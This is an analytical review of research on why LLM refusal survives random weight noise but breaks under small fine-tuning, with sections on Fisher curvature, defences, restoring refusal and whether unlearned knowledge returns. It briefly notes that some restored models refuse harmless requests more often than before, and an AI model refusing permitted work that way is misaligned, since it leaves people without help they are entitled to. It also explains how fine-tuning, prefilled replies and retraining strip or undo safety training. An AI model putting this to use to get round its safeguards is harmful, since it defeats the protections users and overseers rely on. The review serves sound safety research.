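In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary abilities also have basins when generated answers are marked right or wrong. Peng and colleagues had thought the basin was peculiar to safety, because Llama-2's scores in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually along the same random direction. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the scoring, since Peng and colleagues had used the probabilities the model gave to answers, which change smoothly.

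Chen and colleagues add independent random noise of the same typical size to every weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to a noise level of 0.001. Accuracy stayed at 84% on maths and 76% on general knowledge up to 0.0015. Coding accuracy started at 88%, fell to 54% at 0.0045 and reached zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave almost the same curves, so they call this the "most-case" landscape. They saw no clear basin in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. The basin in the 32-billion-parameter model was nearly twice as wide as in the 7-billion one.

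The level floor of a basin shows that the model's answers stay acceptable. This is a weaker result than a flat loss, because a model can assign less probability to its most likely token and still pick it. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin reflects more than unchanged token choices. Their noisy copies of Qwen kept refusing but worded the refusals differently, so the noise was large enough to change which tokens the model picked. However, they report a noise level of 0.01 for this test, well above the level at which coding accuracy is zero in their own table, so the two experiments may not use the same scale.

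Chen and colleagues then used gradient steps to try to find the most damaging perturbation of the same length as the random ones. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, so the basin is not a ball within which all changes are safe. But general loss also rises sharply along a direction that destroys maths, coding and refusal together, so the result is little evidence about refusal in particular.

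Directions taken from fine-tuning are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers, then moved the original weights in the direction of the resulting change. Refusal dropped quickly, while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge changed little. Training on code with hidden security flaws produced a milder version of the same pattern. Safety failed after a smaller move along that direction than along one from training on secure code, but general knowledge lasted about equally far along both. Refusal is sharp along such directions while benchmark accuracy is nearly flat, although accuracy can stay the same when loss changes.

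### Why a random step misses the sharp directions

How can refusal survive large random changes if small chosen ones destroy it? *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a theorem that answers this. Take a random direction g of length 1 in a space with n dimensions, and let P be the projection onto d sensitive directions. Then

average of ‖Pg‖² = d/n

The squares of g's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average for a random direction, so each averages 1/n. The squares of the d coordinates along the sensitive directions therefore add up to d/n on average. This sum is close to d/n for almost every random direction when d is large, and although it varies proportionally more for small d, it is still tiny.

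The theorem also gives the expected damage. For a random step of length η, short enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, the average rise in the refusal loss is

η² Tr(F) / 2n

where F is the Fisher matrix computed on refusals and Tr(F) is the sum of its eigenvalues. Tr(F)/n is the average curvature over all directions, so a random step measures this average and is almost blind to the few largest values.

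Chen and colleagues' figures give a realistic step length. With noise of 0.003 on each weight, their statistical test puts Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score at 0.9 or higher. Across 7 billion weights, noise of that size moves the model a distance of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251.

Suppose that refusal depends on 10 directions, each with a curvature of 1,000 on the refusal loss, and that all other directions are completely flat. The random step has 10/7,000,000,000 of its squared length in those 10 directions, which comes to 0.00009. The refusal loss therefore rises by ½ × 1,000 × 0.00009 = 0.045, too little to matter. A step along one of the 10 directions causes the same rise with a length of only 0.0095, about 26,000 times shorter than the random step.

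The other directions may not be completely flat, and there are so many of them that their curvature can add up. If each had a curvature of 0.00001, the random step would raise the loss by a further 0.3, seven times as much as the 10 sharp directions contribute. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* drops this part of the sum when it simplifies its bound, but dropping it is valid only if the remaining curvature is negligible. A random step might therefore eventually break refusal through many slight effects, without moving far along any sharp direction.

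Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows the same gap from the other side. It applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. If such a model has an average safety score of p at noise level σ, then after a move of length t in any direction at all, the score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once t reaches 0.0038. This is some 65,000 times shorter than the distance of 251 that the noise itself covers. The two distances are compatible because the noise is spread over 7 billion directions, and along any single one it typically moves the model by only 0.003.

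Chen and colleagues also report a distance of 26 between the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and its base model. All the training that produced the chat version, including safety training, moved the weights about a tenth as far as a random step that leaves refusal mostly intact. They didn't test the base model's refusals, but Peng and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often on the base version of Llama-2 than on the chat version. Staying within the radius of the basin therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

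### The Fisher matrix on refusals

Random steps can't detect a few sharp refusal directions, so the random-step results don't rule them out. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* looks for them directly, using gradients on 100 completions labelled safe from the public BeaverTails dataset. It treats each weight matrix separately, compresses its gradients with a random projection, and calculates the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix. In every kind of matrix it examines, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

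That is weaker evidence than it may seem. One hundred gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however large the matrix is, so the estimate had to have low rank. The steep drop among those eigenvalues is a real finding, but large networks usually have a few dominant eigenvalues on any data, and the researchers didn't measure ordinary text for comparison. A completion labelled safe is also not necessarily a refusal.

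They also prove that the Fisher matrix has low rank if the gradients with respect to a layer's outputs span only r dimensions. For a square weight matrix of width m, the rank is then at most r × m. With r = 10 and m = 4,096, this allows up to 40,960 directions, which is only 0.24% of the total but far more than "a few".

*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares a chat model's Fisher eigenvalues on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals to those on 100 science questions paired with correct answers. For each weight matrix, it keeps the 64 largest eigenvalues and measures how much of the total the top few account for.

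| Share of the 64 largest eigenvalues | Refusals | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue, average | 0.491 | 0.271 |
| Top five eigenvalues, average | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Top eigenvalue, second-to-last layer | 0.718 | 0.223 |

Refusal is more concentrated than science knowledge on all three measures. The shares would be smaller if the total included every eigenvalue instead of only the largest 64. A separate estimate of the number of important directions gave a smaller difference, with 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions.

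Repetition may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o wrote the target refusals, and many probably begin similarly, while the answers to science questions vary. If all 100 examples had the same gradient, the Fisher matrix would have a single nonzero eigenvalue and its share would be 1. Refusals really are similar, so this doesn't make the result an error. But harmless questions that all had the same answer might look just as concentrated, and the experiment didn't test this.

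### Can safety training make refusal flatter?

The researchers next gave the chat model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This cut the attack success rate from 6% to zero and lowered the largest refusal eigenvalue by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. The researchers conclude that alignment makes the geometry of safety flatter, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* holds that alignment lies in a few directions with sharp curvature.

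These claims are compatible because the first is about the absolute size of the eigenvalues and the second depends on their relative size. Suppose the refusal eigenvalues are 50, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10, so the largest is half the total. If training divides them all by 100, the largest falls to 0.5 but is still half the total. Refusal has become flatter in every direction while remaining just as concentrated.

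The researchers' estimate of the Fisher matrix may also exaggerate the flattening. They computed the empirical Fisher, using fixed target refusals, instead of the true Fisher, which uses replies drawn from the model's own predictions. They took these targets from the same dataset as the extra training, so the trained model had probably learned to predict them very well.

A simple case shows how much this could matter. Reduce the model's reply to a choice between refusing, with probability q, and complying. Let z be the internal score that sets this probability, so that q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two estimates of curvature with respect to z are

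true Fisher: q(1 − q)

empirical Fisher with refusal as the fixed target: (1 − q)²

At q = 0.5, the true and empirical values are both 0.25. If training raises q to 0.95, the true value falls to 0.0475, about a fifth of what it was, while the empirical value falls to 0.0025, a hundredth. A hundredfold drop in the measured eigenvalues could therefore accompany a much smaller drop in the true curvature. This example leaves out any change in how strongly the weights affect z, so it doesn't show how much of the measured drop is real. The researchers could find out by repeating the measurement with refusals sampled from each model.

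Even a real drop in curvature wouldn't protect refusal from larger weight changes. Suppose the log-odds of refusal, z, start at 5, which means the model refuses with probability 99.3%, and moving one unit in some weight direction lowers z by 1. The curvature at the start is only about 0.0066. For a move of five units, the quadratic approximation predicts that the behavioural loss, measured as KL divergence, will rise by ½ × 0.0066 × 25 = 0.08. It actually rises by 0.65, and the model refuses only half the time, because the curvature grows as the model becomes less confident. This may be one reason the basins have flat floors and steep edges.

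### Flat on which loss?

These Fisher measurements all concern refusals, so by the mixture formula the directions they identify as sharp could still be nearly flat on general loss, depending on how much the model's predictions on ordinary text change along them.

To test this, researchers would take a leading eigenvector v of the refusal Fisher matrix and calculate its curvature on ordinary text:

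vᵀF_general v = average of (g · v)²

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of a token sampled from the model's own predictions on ordinary text, and g · v is the component of that gradient along v. Once v is known, the calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require the whole matrix F_general. Researchers would need to compare the result with the same quantity for random directions and for the sharpest directions on ordinary text. They should also move the weights along v until refusal fails and record the rise in general loss, since the curvature may change along the way.

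Neither *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* nor *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports this measurement. The second comes close, with Fisher matrices for refusals and for science questions, but it compares the sizes of their eigenvalues, not the curvature of one task along the other's directions. Science questions are also a narrow substitute for ordinary text. Arditi and colleagues did the second half of the test, but their edit does not necessarily lie along the leading eigenvectors of the refusal Fisher matrix.

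Those eigenvectors could be either flat or sharp on general loss. Refusal curvature is most concentrated in the last few layers, whose outputs feed almost directly into the next-token probabilities. A direction there might matter only when the model is about to apologise. Or it might make words such as "I" or "sorry" more likely in all kinds of text, which would make it sharp on general loss too.

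## Why does harmless fine-tuning break refusal, and why is it easily restored?

Training a chat model on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers can make it comply with most harmful requests. If refusal depends on weight directions along which the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat, changing the weights along them barely affects that loss. This can help explain why refusal is easy to lose, but not what moves the weights. Gradient descent moves them in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is close to zero along a flat direction, so something else must cause the change.

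Harmless fine-tuning may break refusal because a direction that is flat on general loss can still have a slope on the fine-tuning loss. If every fine-tuning example shows an assistant doing as the user asks, training may lower the loss partly by making compliance more likely in general. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which tracks how far training moves the weights towards dangerous directions, reviews several other explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a small change to those tokens is enough to undo its effect.

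*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that fine-tuning can damage refusal even if the initial gradient has almost no component along the directions that refusal depends on.

### How training could curve towards refusal

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights θ*, and let ∇g be the Hessian of the same loss. F is the Fisher matrix on refusals, and P is the projection onto its d sharpest directions. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

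1. Refusal is sharp along those d directions, each with a curvature of at least λ, and nearly flat along all the others.
2. The fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to the sharp directions, so ‖Pg‖ is at most some small ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path of training towards them, so that ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ is at least γ.

The third part comes from treating training as smooth motion. The weights set off with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient itself changes, at a rate of ∇g times the velocity, which is −∇g g. The velocity is minus the gradient, so the weights have an acceleration of +∇g g. After a training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), they have moved by

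θ(t) − θ* ≈ −tg + (t²/2)∇g g

By the second part of the condition, the first term contributes almost nothing along the sharp refusal directions. By the third part, the second term does contribute, so the movement along them grows as t². The refusal loss rises with the square of that movement, which gives a lower bound on the harm of order

λγ²t⁴

In this form, γ measures only the acceleration along the sharp directions. The formal definition in part 3 also includes the curvature, through F^½, so the bound there is of order γ²t⁴. If the gradient had a clear component along the sharp directions from the start, the movement would grow as t and the harm as t². Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 4 instead of 16.

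A model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a weight that the new task needs, let y be one that refusal needs, and let the fine-tuning loss be

½(x + 0.1y)² − x

Both weights start at zero, where the fine-tuning loss has zero slope along y and a curvature of only 0.01, compared with 1 along x. Training first increases x to about t. This creates a slope of about 0.1t along y, which moves y to about −0.05t². If the refusal loss has a curvature of 1,000 along y, it rises by about 1.25t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.002 at t = 0.2. Without the 0.1y term, the fine-tuning loss would be completely flat along y, and y would never move.

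The same limit applies in general. If the fine-tuning loss has no negative curvature, its acceleration along a direction v of length 1 can't exceed

√(a · gᵀ∇g g)

where a is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss along v. When a is zero, so is the acceleration. The mechanism therefore needs the refusal directions to be slightly curved on the fine-tuning loss. The square root means that a little curvature can go a long way, as in the example, where a curvature of 0.01 allows an acceleration of 0.1.

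### Problems with the bound

The proof doesn't rule out zero harm, because it approximates the harm by a quadratic formula whose error can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows as t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short training times. At t = 0.01 it is 100 times larger, ignoring constants.

The result may be repairable. If the gradient is exactly at right angles to every direction that affects refusal, the cubic error vanishes and the harm is of order t⁴. But the size of the harm then also depends on how the log-probabilities of refusals curve along g. The theorem omits this curvature, which could add to the acceleration's effect or cancel it.

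*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also concludes that curvature makes defences fail if they work by removing the part of the gradient along refusal directions. This is right if a defence removes that part only at the start, but removing it at every step keeps the weights from moving within the protected subspace, however curved the fine-tuning loss is. The remaining danger is that refusal comes to depend on different directions as the other weights change. An appendix allows for this rotation, but the quartic bound then holds only if the acceleration is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

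### Testing the overlap score

The researchers tested a simpler prediction, which is that fine-tuning does more harm when it moves the weights further along the sharp refusal directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and, with F estimated as described in the previous section, calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix:

OS = (RΔW)ᵀF(RΔW)

ΔW is the change in the matrix, written out as one long list, and R is a random projection that compresses the list to 4,096 numbers. Apart from a factor of ½ and the compression, this is the quadratic estimate of the harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each model's replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

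| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2 3B, all weights | Llama-3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
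| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Alpaca Top 100 consists of harmless-looking examples that other researchers had picked, by comparing gradients, because they were likely to damage safety.

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was much higher for the datasets that teach a model to answer harmful requests or give either kind of bad advice than for the ordinary datasets. But the score failed on Alpaca Top 100, which raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models without scoring clearly above the ordinary datasets. GSM8K looks like a similar failure in Qwen, where it raised harmfulness to 3.42 even though the paper counts it among the low-overlap datasets. These cases most need explaining, because the data is harmless and the damage is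 large.

Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness at 1.10, no higher than before, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more harmful.

Even a perfect score would not have confirmed the theory of curved paths, because the score uses the total change in the weights, whether the initial slope or the curvature caused it. The researchers did not measure the coupling term because they considered ∇g too demanding to compute. The full matrix is too demanding, but the condition needs only the product ∇g g, which Granziol and Juarev's method of comparing gradients at two nearby points would estimate well. Recording the refusal loss during training would also test the theory,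 since early harm should grow as t² if the initial slope causes it and as t⁴ if curvature does.

### A disrupted route to refusal

According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but fine-tuning has disrupted the route from recognising them to refusing. The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with copies of each that had extra safety training on either 256 examples or the 10,000 mentioned earlier. These copies started with an attack success rate of zero. The researchers then trained all the weights on 100 random Alpaca examples for five epochs.

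Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in the original Llama, from 0 to 85.7% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 0 to 59.6% in the version with 10,000. In the three Qwen models it ended between 64% and 72%. Dolly, another set of general instructions, had similar effects. Alpaca also had a similar effect on a Llama model that had learned to refuse through direct preference optimization. Attack success in that model reached 67% after 100 examples and only 68% after 5,000.

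The researchers conclude that training examples whose gradients conflict with safety worsen the damage to refusal but aren't necessary for it. A common explanation attributes the damage to a few unusual examples of this kind. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the three Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Attack success still rose to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second way of choosing low-conflict examples gave 62% to 71%.

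This doesn't rule out that the fine-tuning gradient pushes directly against refusal. The selection ranks Alpaca examples only against each other, and nearly all of them show an assistant complying, so even the lowest-ranked examples may push against refusal. In the model with 256 safety examples, choosing low-conflict data lowered attack success from 83% to 54%, which is a large effect for a selection that depends only on the slope at the start of fine-tuning.

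### Did fine-tuning damage the last layers?

The researchers believe the damage is mainly near the output. After fine-tuning, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the last layer's MLP output. For science questions, the same matrix became only about 1.2 times as sharp. In the middle layers, refusal became flatter.

But they measured this sharpening after refusal had broken, so it may be a result of the damage. Their estimate uses fixed refusals as the target outputs, and in the two-outcome example from the previous section, it equals (1 − q)², where q is the probability of refusing. If q falls from 95% to 83%, the estimate rises more than 11-fold, even if the weights affect the model's choice exactly as before. A fall in confidence wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the difference between layers may still be informative.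 Measuring the sharpness after every few training steps would show whether it rose before refusal broke.

The researchers also used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the signals in earlier layers to show which words they make more likely. They compared words that open a refusal with words that open a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, which is evidence that some of the refusal signal had survived. But the compliance words gained strength earlier and finished higher.

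They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the activation after the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal words and compliance words. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the final layer controls the switch, but we should expect a result near 100% wherever the damage lies. The model calculates the next word directly from that activation, which already includes the effects of every earlier layer. To locate the damage, they would need to replace one layer's own contribution, or restore the original weights of one layer at a time.

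Starting the fine-tuned model's reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 86% to 35% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 60% to 2% in the version with 10,000. This changed no weights, so the model could still produce refusals. It is weaker evidence that the model still recognised harm, because a reply that opens with an apology naturally continues as a refusal for almost any request. Starting replies to harmless requests with the same words would show how much of the effect depends on recognising harm.

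The signal may also survive some kinds of fine-tuning better than others. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 10 harmful examples weakened the activations linked to refusal and shifted their directions. This suggests that the training changed the signal as well as its effect on the model's output. Because the training data was harmful, the results may not carry over to Alpaca.

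### How much general ability does the model lose?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training the original Llama model on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of the ability that the test measures. Qwen held up better, falling from 74.3% to 69.7%, or about 9% of its score above guessing. The paper describes the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of refusal, but Llama's loss doesn't look mild. The weight change that broke refusal in Llama was clearly not along a direction in which general ability is flat.

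The experiments with LoRA are better evidence for flatness. The researchers also tried ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware training. Before each step it shifts the weights a little in a direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at the shifted point, which favours regions where the fine-tuning loss is flat. These are the results for Llama:

| Training on Alpaca | Attack success, original model | MMLU, original model | Attack success, 256 safety examples | MMLU, 256 safety examples |
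|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 0% | 66.5% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 74.8% | 30.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 67.5% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 58.8% | 64.5% |
| ASAM, 100 examples | 63.3% | 59.6% | 77.6% | 56.2% |
| ASAM, 5,000 examples | 68.5% | 35.9% | 67.3% | 31.9% |

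LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples raised attack success from 0 to 58.8% in the model with extra safety training, while its MMLU score fell by only 2 points. Harmless data can therefore break refusal with little loss of general ability, at least as measured by a multiple-choice test. Training all the weights on 100 examples weakens refusal more, but it also damages much else in the model.

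LoRA protected refusal well at 100 examples and less well at 5,000. ASAM helped little in Llama. In the original Qwen, it cut attack success from 63.6% to 32.7% at 100 examples but didn't help at 5,000. The researchers credit both methods with keeping refusal less sharp in the last layers, but they report no Fisher measurements for either. ASAM steers training toward flat regions of the fine-tuning loss, where refusal is not necessarily flatter. LoRA may protect refusal simply by changing the model less, since it also left MMLU scores almost unchanged. A fairer comparison would train with each method until the model had learned the new task equally well.

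### What happens when researchers restrict the weights?

If fine-tuning broke refusal by overwriting the weights that refusal relies on, freezing those weights should protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat. They ranked the weights by their importance for safety, froze the top share and trained the rest on Alpaca:

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | Attack success, 50 examples | Attack success, 100 examples |
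|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the weights that matter most for refusal helped only when fine-tuning used just 10 examples and the frozen weights made up a large share of the model. With 50 or more examples, freezing made almost no difference. Evidently, fine-tuning can make the model comply by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that it creates new pathways that bypass the existing safety mechanism.

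The result fits both accounts above. A sharp refusal direction usually involves many weights, and training can still move the model partly along it when two thirds of them are frozen. Freezing only the MLPs in the last few layers would be a better test of the routing account, which predicts that this would protect refusal much more than freezing the same number of weights elsewhere.

Other defences restrict directions instead of single weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, take the difference between chat and base weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, and treat it as an alignment direction. Moving a chat model along this direction left it safe over a much longer distance than moving it along a direction from harmful fine-tuning, by a factor of 13 in Llama-2 and more than 40 in Qwen-2 and Gemma-2. They therefore add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

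L = L_task + β‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where C projects a weight change onto the alignment direction and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model can move freely along the alignment direction but pays for moving in any other.

In their standard test, they used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 90% news classification and 10% harmful. The penalty reduced the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% without changing accuracy on the news task (84.3%). With no harmful examples, only 2.4% of replies were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6% with the penalty. The method is therefore useful against contaminated data, but this experiment can't show much about harmless data because there was so little damage to prevent.

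Yang and colleagues' method may also work for a simpler reason than the one they give. If the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, as it is in their similarity measurements, almost all of any update lies outside it. The average cosine similarity between harmful updates and the alignment direction was 0.0006, where 0 means a right angle. Penalising everything outside the alignment direction is then nearly the same as penalising the total size of the update. They also tried penalising only the part along the alignment direction. This didn't help, but such a penalty restricts almost none of the update. Comparing their method with a penalty on the update's total size would show whether the direction matters.

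### Why a few examples restore refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 10 safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, but it took 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusal by training for 10 passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to summarise dialogues, 30.9% of attacks succeeded. Training on the one example reduced this to zero without lowering the model's summarisation score. It also reduced attack success from 95.5% to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to write database queries, attack success fell from 15.4% to zero while MMLU stayed at 45.8%. Restoring refusal thus moved the weights along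 a direction in which benchmark accuracy was almost perfectly flat.

Here the push is easy to identify because the training data consists of refusals. The refusal loss is steepest along the directions that affect refusal most, so a short step has a large effect. The push is also stronger for a broken model than for an intact one. When the choice is between refusing and complying, the slope of the loss on a refusal is 1 − q, where q is again the probability of refusing. The slope is 0.01 for a model that refuses 99% of the time and 0.85 for one that refuses 15% of the time. If general loss is also nearly flat along these directions, it barely counteracts the change.

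Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation. They found that in each matrix, the gradient from one refusal was concentrated in a few directions, with the top 20 accounting for 86% to 95% of its squared length. These directions overlapped strongly with those from a batch of 256 refusals, and applying only the top 20 restored safety. They also prove that, under some standard assumptions about the loss, the number of training steps needed doesn't depend on the size of the model if the loss's curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

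The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so any short exchange gives a low-rank gradient, whether the model refuses a request or answers a question about cooking. This makes the concentration less remarkable. The overlap with the batch is better evidence that different refusals push the model in similar directions, although their shared wording probably explains some of the overlap.

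### Is it the original refusal that returns?

Refusal might return quickly because fine-tuning left the safety training largely in place. Or refusal might be easy to learn for any model that can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as base models can. Giving the same 10 examples to a base model with no safety training would help distinguish these explanations. Ponkshe and colleagues' base models learned only a little refusal from safe replies, which suggests that earlier safety training helps, but their training data was different.

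The restored models don't behave exactly like the originals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with database queries, attack success in Mistral 7B started at 23.6%, rose to 34.5% after fine-tuning and fell to 17.0% after the single safety example. Qwen2.5-7B also ended below its starting point. The example seems to have made these models more inclined to refuse in general than they were originally. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning makes models reject harmless requests. One example probably doesn't have this effect, since the restored Llama-2 model matched the original's score for open-ended conversation.

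Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that the original safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. They compared each model's loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. For harmful content, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.99 in four of six models and at least 0.77 in the other two. For ordinary instructions, the correlation was 0.55 or lower.

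However, the correlation could be high even if the model no longer refused at all. If fine-tuning raised the loss on every refusal by 5, the correlation would still be 1. It's also unclear whether the comparison involved refusals, because the harmful benchmark consists of requests without answers. The losses may only show that the same requests are still hard for the models to predict.

Their restoration method is more informative, because it deliberately looks for directions that are flat on the loss to be preserved. It changes the weights by

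Δθ = H_retain⁻¹ ∇L_forget

where H_retain is the Hessian on ordinary examples and L_forget is the loss on harmful ones. The inverse Hessian divides the slope along each eigenvector by the curvature there. If two directions have the same slope on harmful examples, but curvatures of 100 and 0.01 on ordinary ones, the method moves 10,000 times further along the flatter one. In practice Bach and colleagues use an approximation that also includes some curvature from harmful examples, and they change only the LoRA weights.

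Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on Dolly with LoRA had raised its harmful response rate from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the method brought the rate down to 3.0%. The method also lowered the rate from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 21.4% to zero in Llama-2 7B. Scores on school maths rose in all three models. But the loss on Dolly rose by 0.1 to 0.2. That is at least seven times the increase in loss on web text that Arditi and colleagues measured when they removed refusal from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two measurements use different text and models, but this restoration did not follow an especially flat direction of the fine-tuning loss.

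Restored refusal was also weaker under attack than the original model's. Bach and colleagues began each of Llama-3.1's replies to harmful requests with four words that weren't part of a refusal. The original model then gave a harmful answer 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the restored model 63.0%. A low attack success rate on plain requests is therefore not enough to show that refusal has fully recovered.

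Refusal can even be restored without changing the weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) runs a small classifier beside the fine-tuned model and returns a refusal when the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, which reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%. These refusals come from the classifier, so they are not evidence that the model's own refusal mechanism survived.

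## How quickly do unlearned or hidden capabilities return?

A few safety examples can restore refusal to a model that has lost it. Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove can return about as fast. After training on ten examples of ordinary biology, one model regained most of the hazardous biology knowledge that researchers had tried to make it forget. In both cases, the model might have recovered what it had or learned it again. These possibilities are easier to tell apart for knowledge, because a fact has a right answer and nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's.

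### How unlearning methods work

The common method of raising the forget-set loss while keeping the retain-set loss low is called gradient difference. It minimizes

L = −L_forget + αL_retain

The coefficient α sets how strongly training preserves performance on the retain set. With α = 0, the method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse and tends to damage other abilities.

Preference-style losses such as negative preference optimization (NPO) change the model more gently than gradient ascent. NPO compares the changed model's probability of giving a forget-set answer with the original model's. Its gradient fades once the new probability is far below the original, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability.

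RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a few of the model's layers so that hazardous text produces activations close to random noise, while harmless text produces the same activations as before.

Researchers can also train a model on false facts. To make it forget that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, they train it on sentences that give the year as 1971, 1973 or 1978.

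All these losses depend on the model's outputs or activations on the forget set. A model can therefore score well by blocking access to a fact its weights still hold.

### The relearning test and its confound

Retraining can restore nearly everything that unlearning seemed to remove. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning by gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's score from 78.9 to 0, and retraining raised it back to 78.2. Jailbreaks, altered prompts and storing the weights at lower precision did not restore the knowledge.

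If the retraining data contains the forgotten facts, though, the model may learn them again, just as a model that had never seen them would. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass over the forget set degraded the unlearning achieved by both its own method and PDU, its strongest competitor on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. This shows that someone with the data can easily undo the unlearning, but not that the model had retained the knowledge.

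Fast recovery is a hint that the facts were never fully removed, but it needs a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model that had really lost the facts would take to learn them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out one such comparison, in which a control model trained without the forget set gets the same retraining. This is practical when researchers added the facts by fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, it would mean training the whole model again.

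### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights by splitting the facts into two parts, T and V. The researchers unlearn both, fine-tune the model on T, and measure its accuracy only on V. Training on T doesn't teach the model V because the facts are independent. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If the model then answers questions about V correctly, the information must have survived in its weights.

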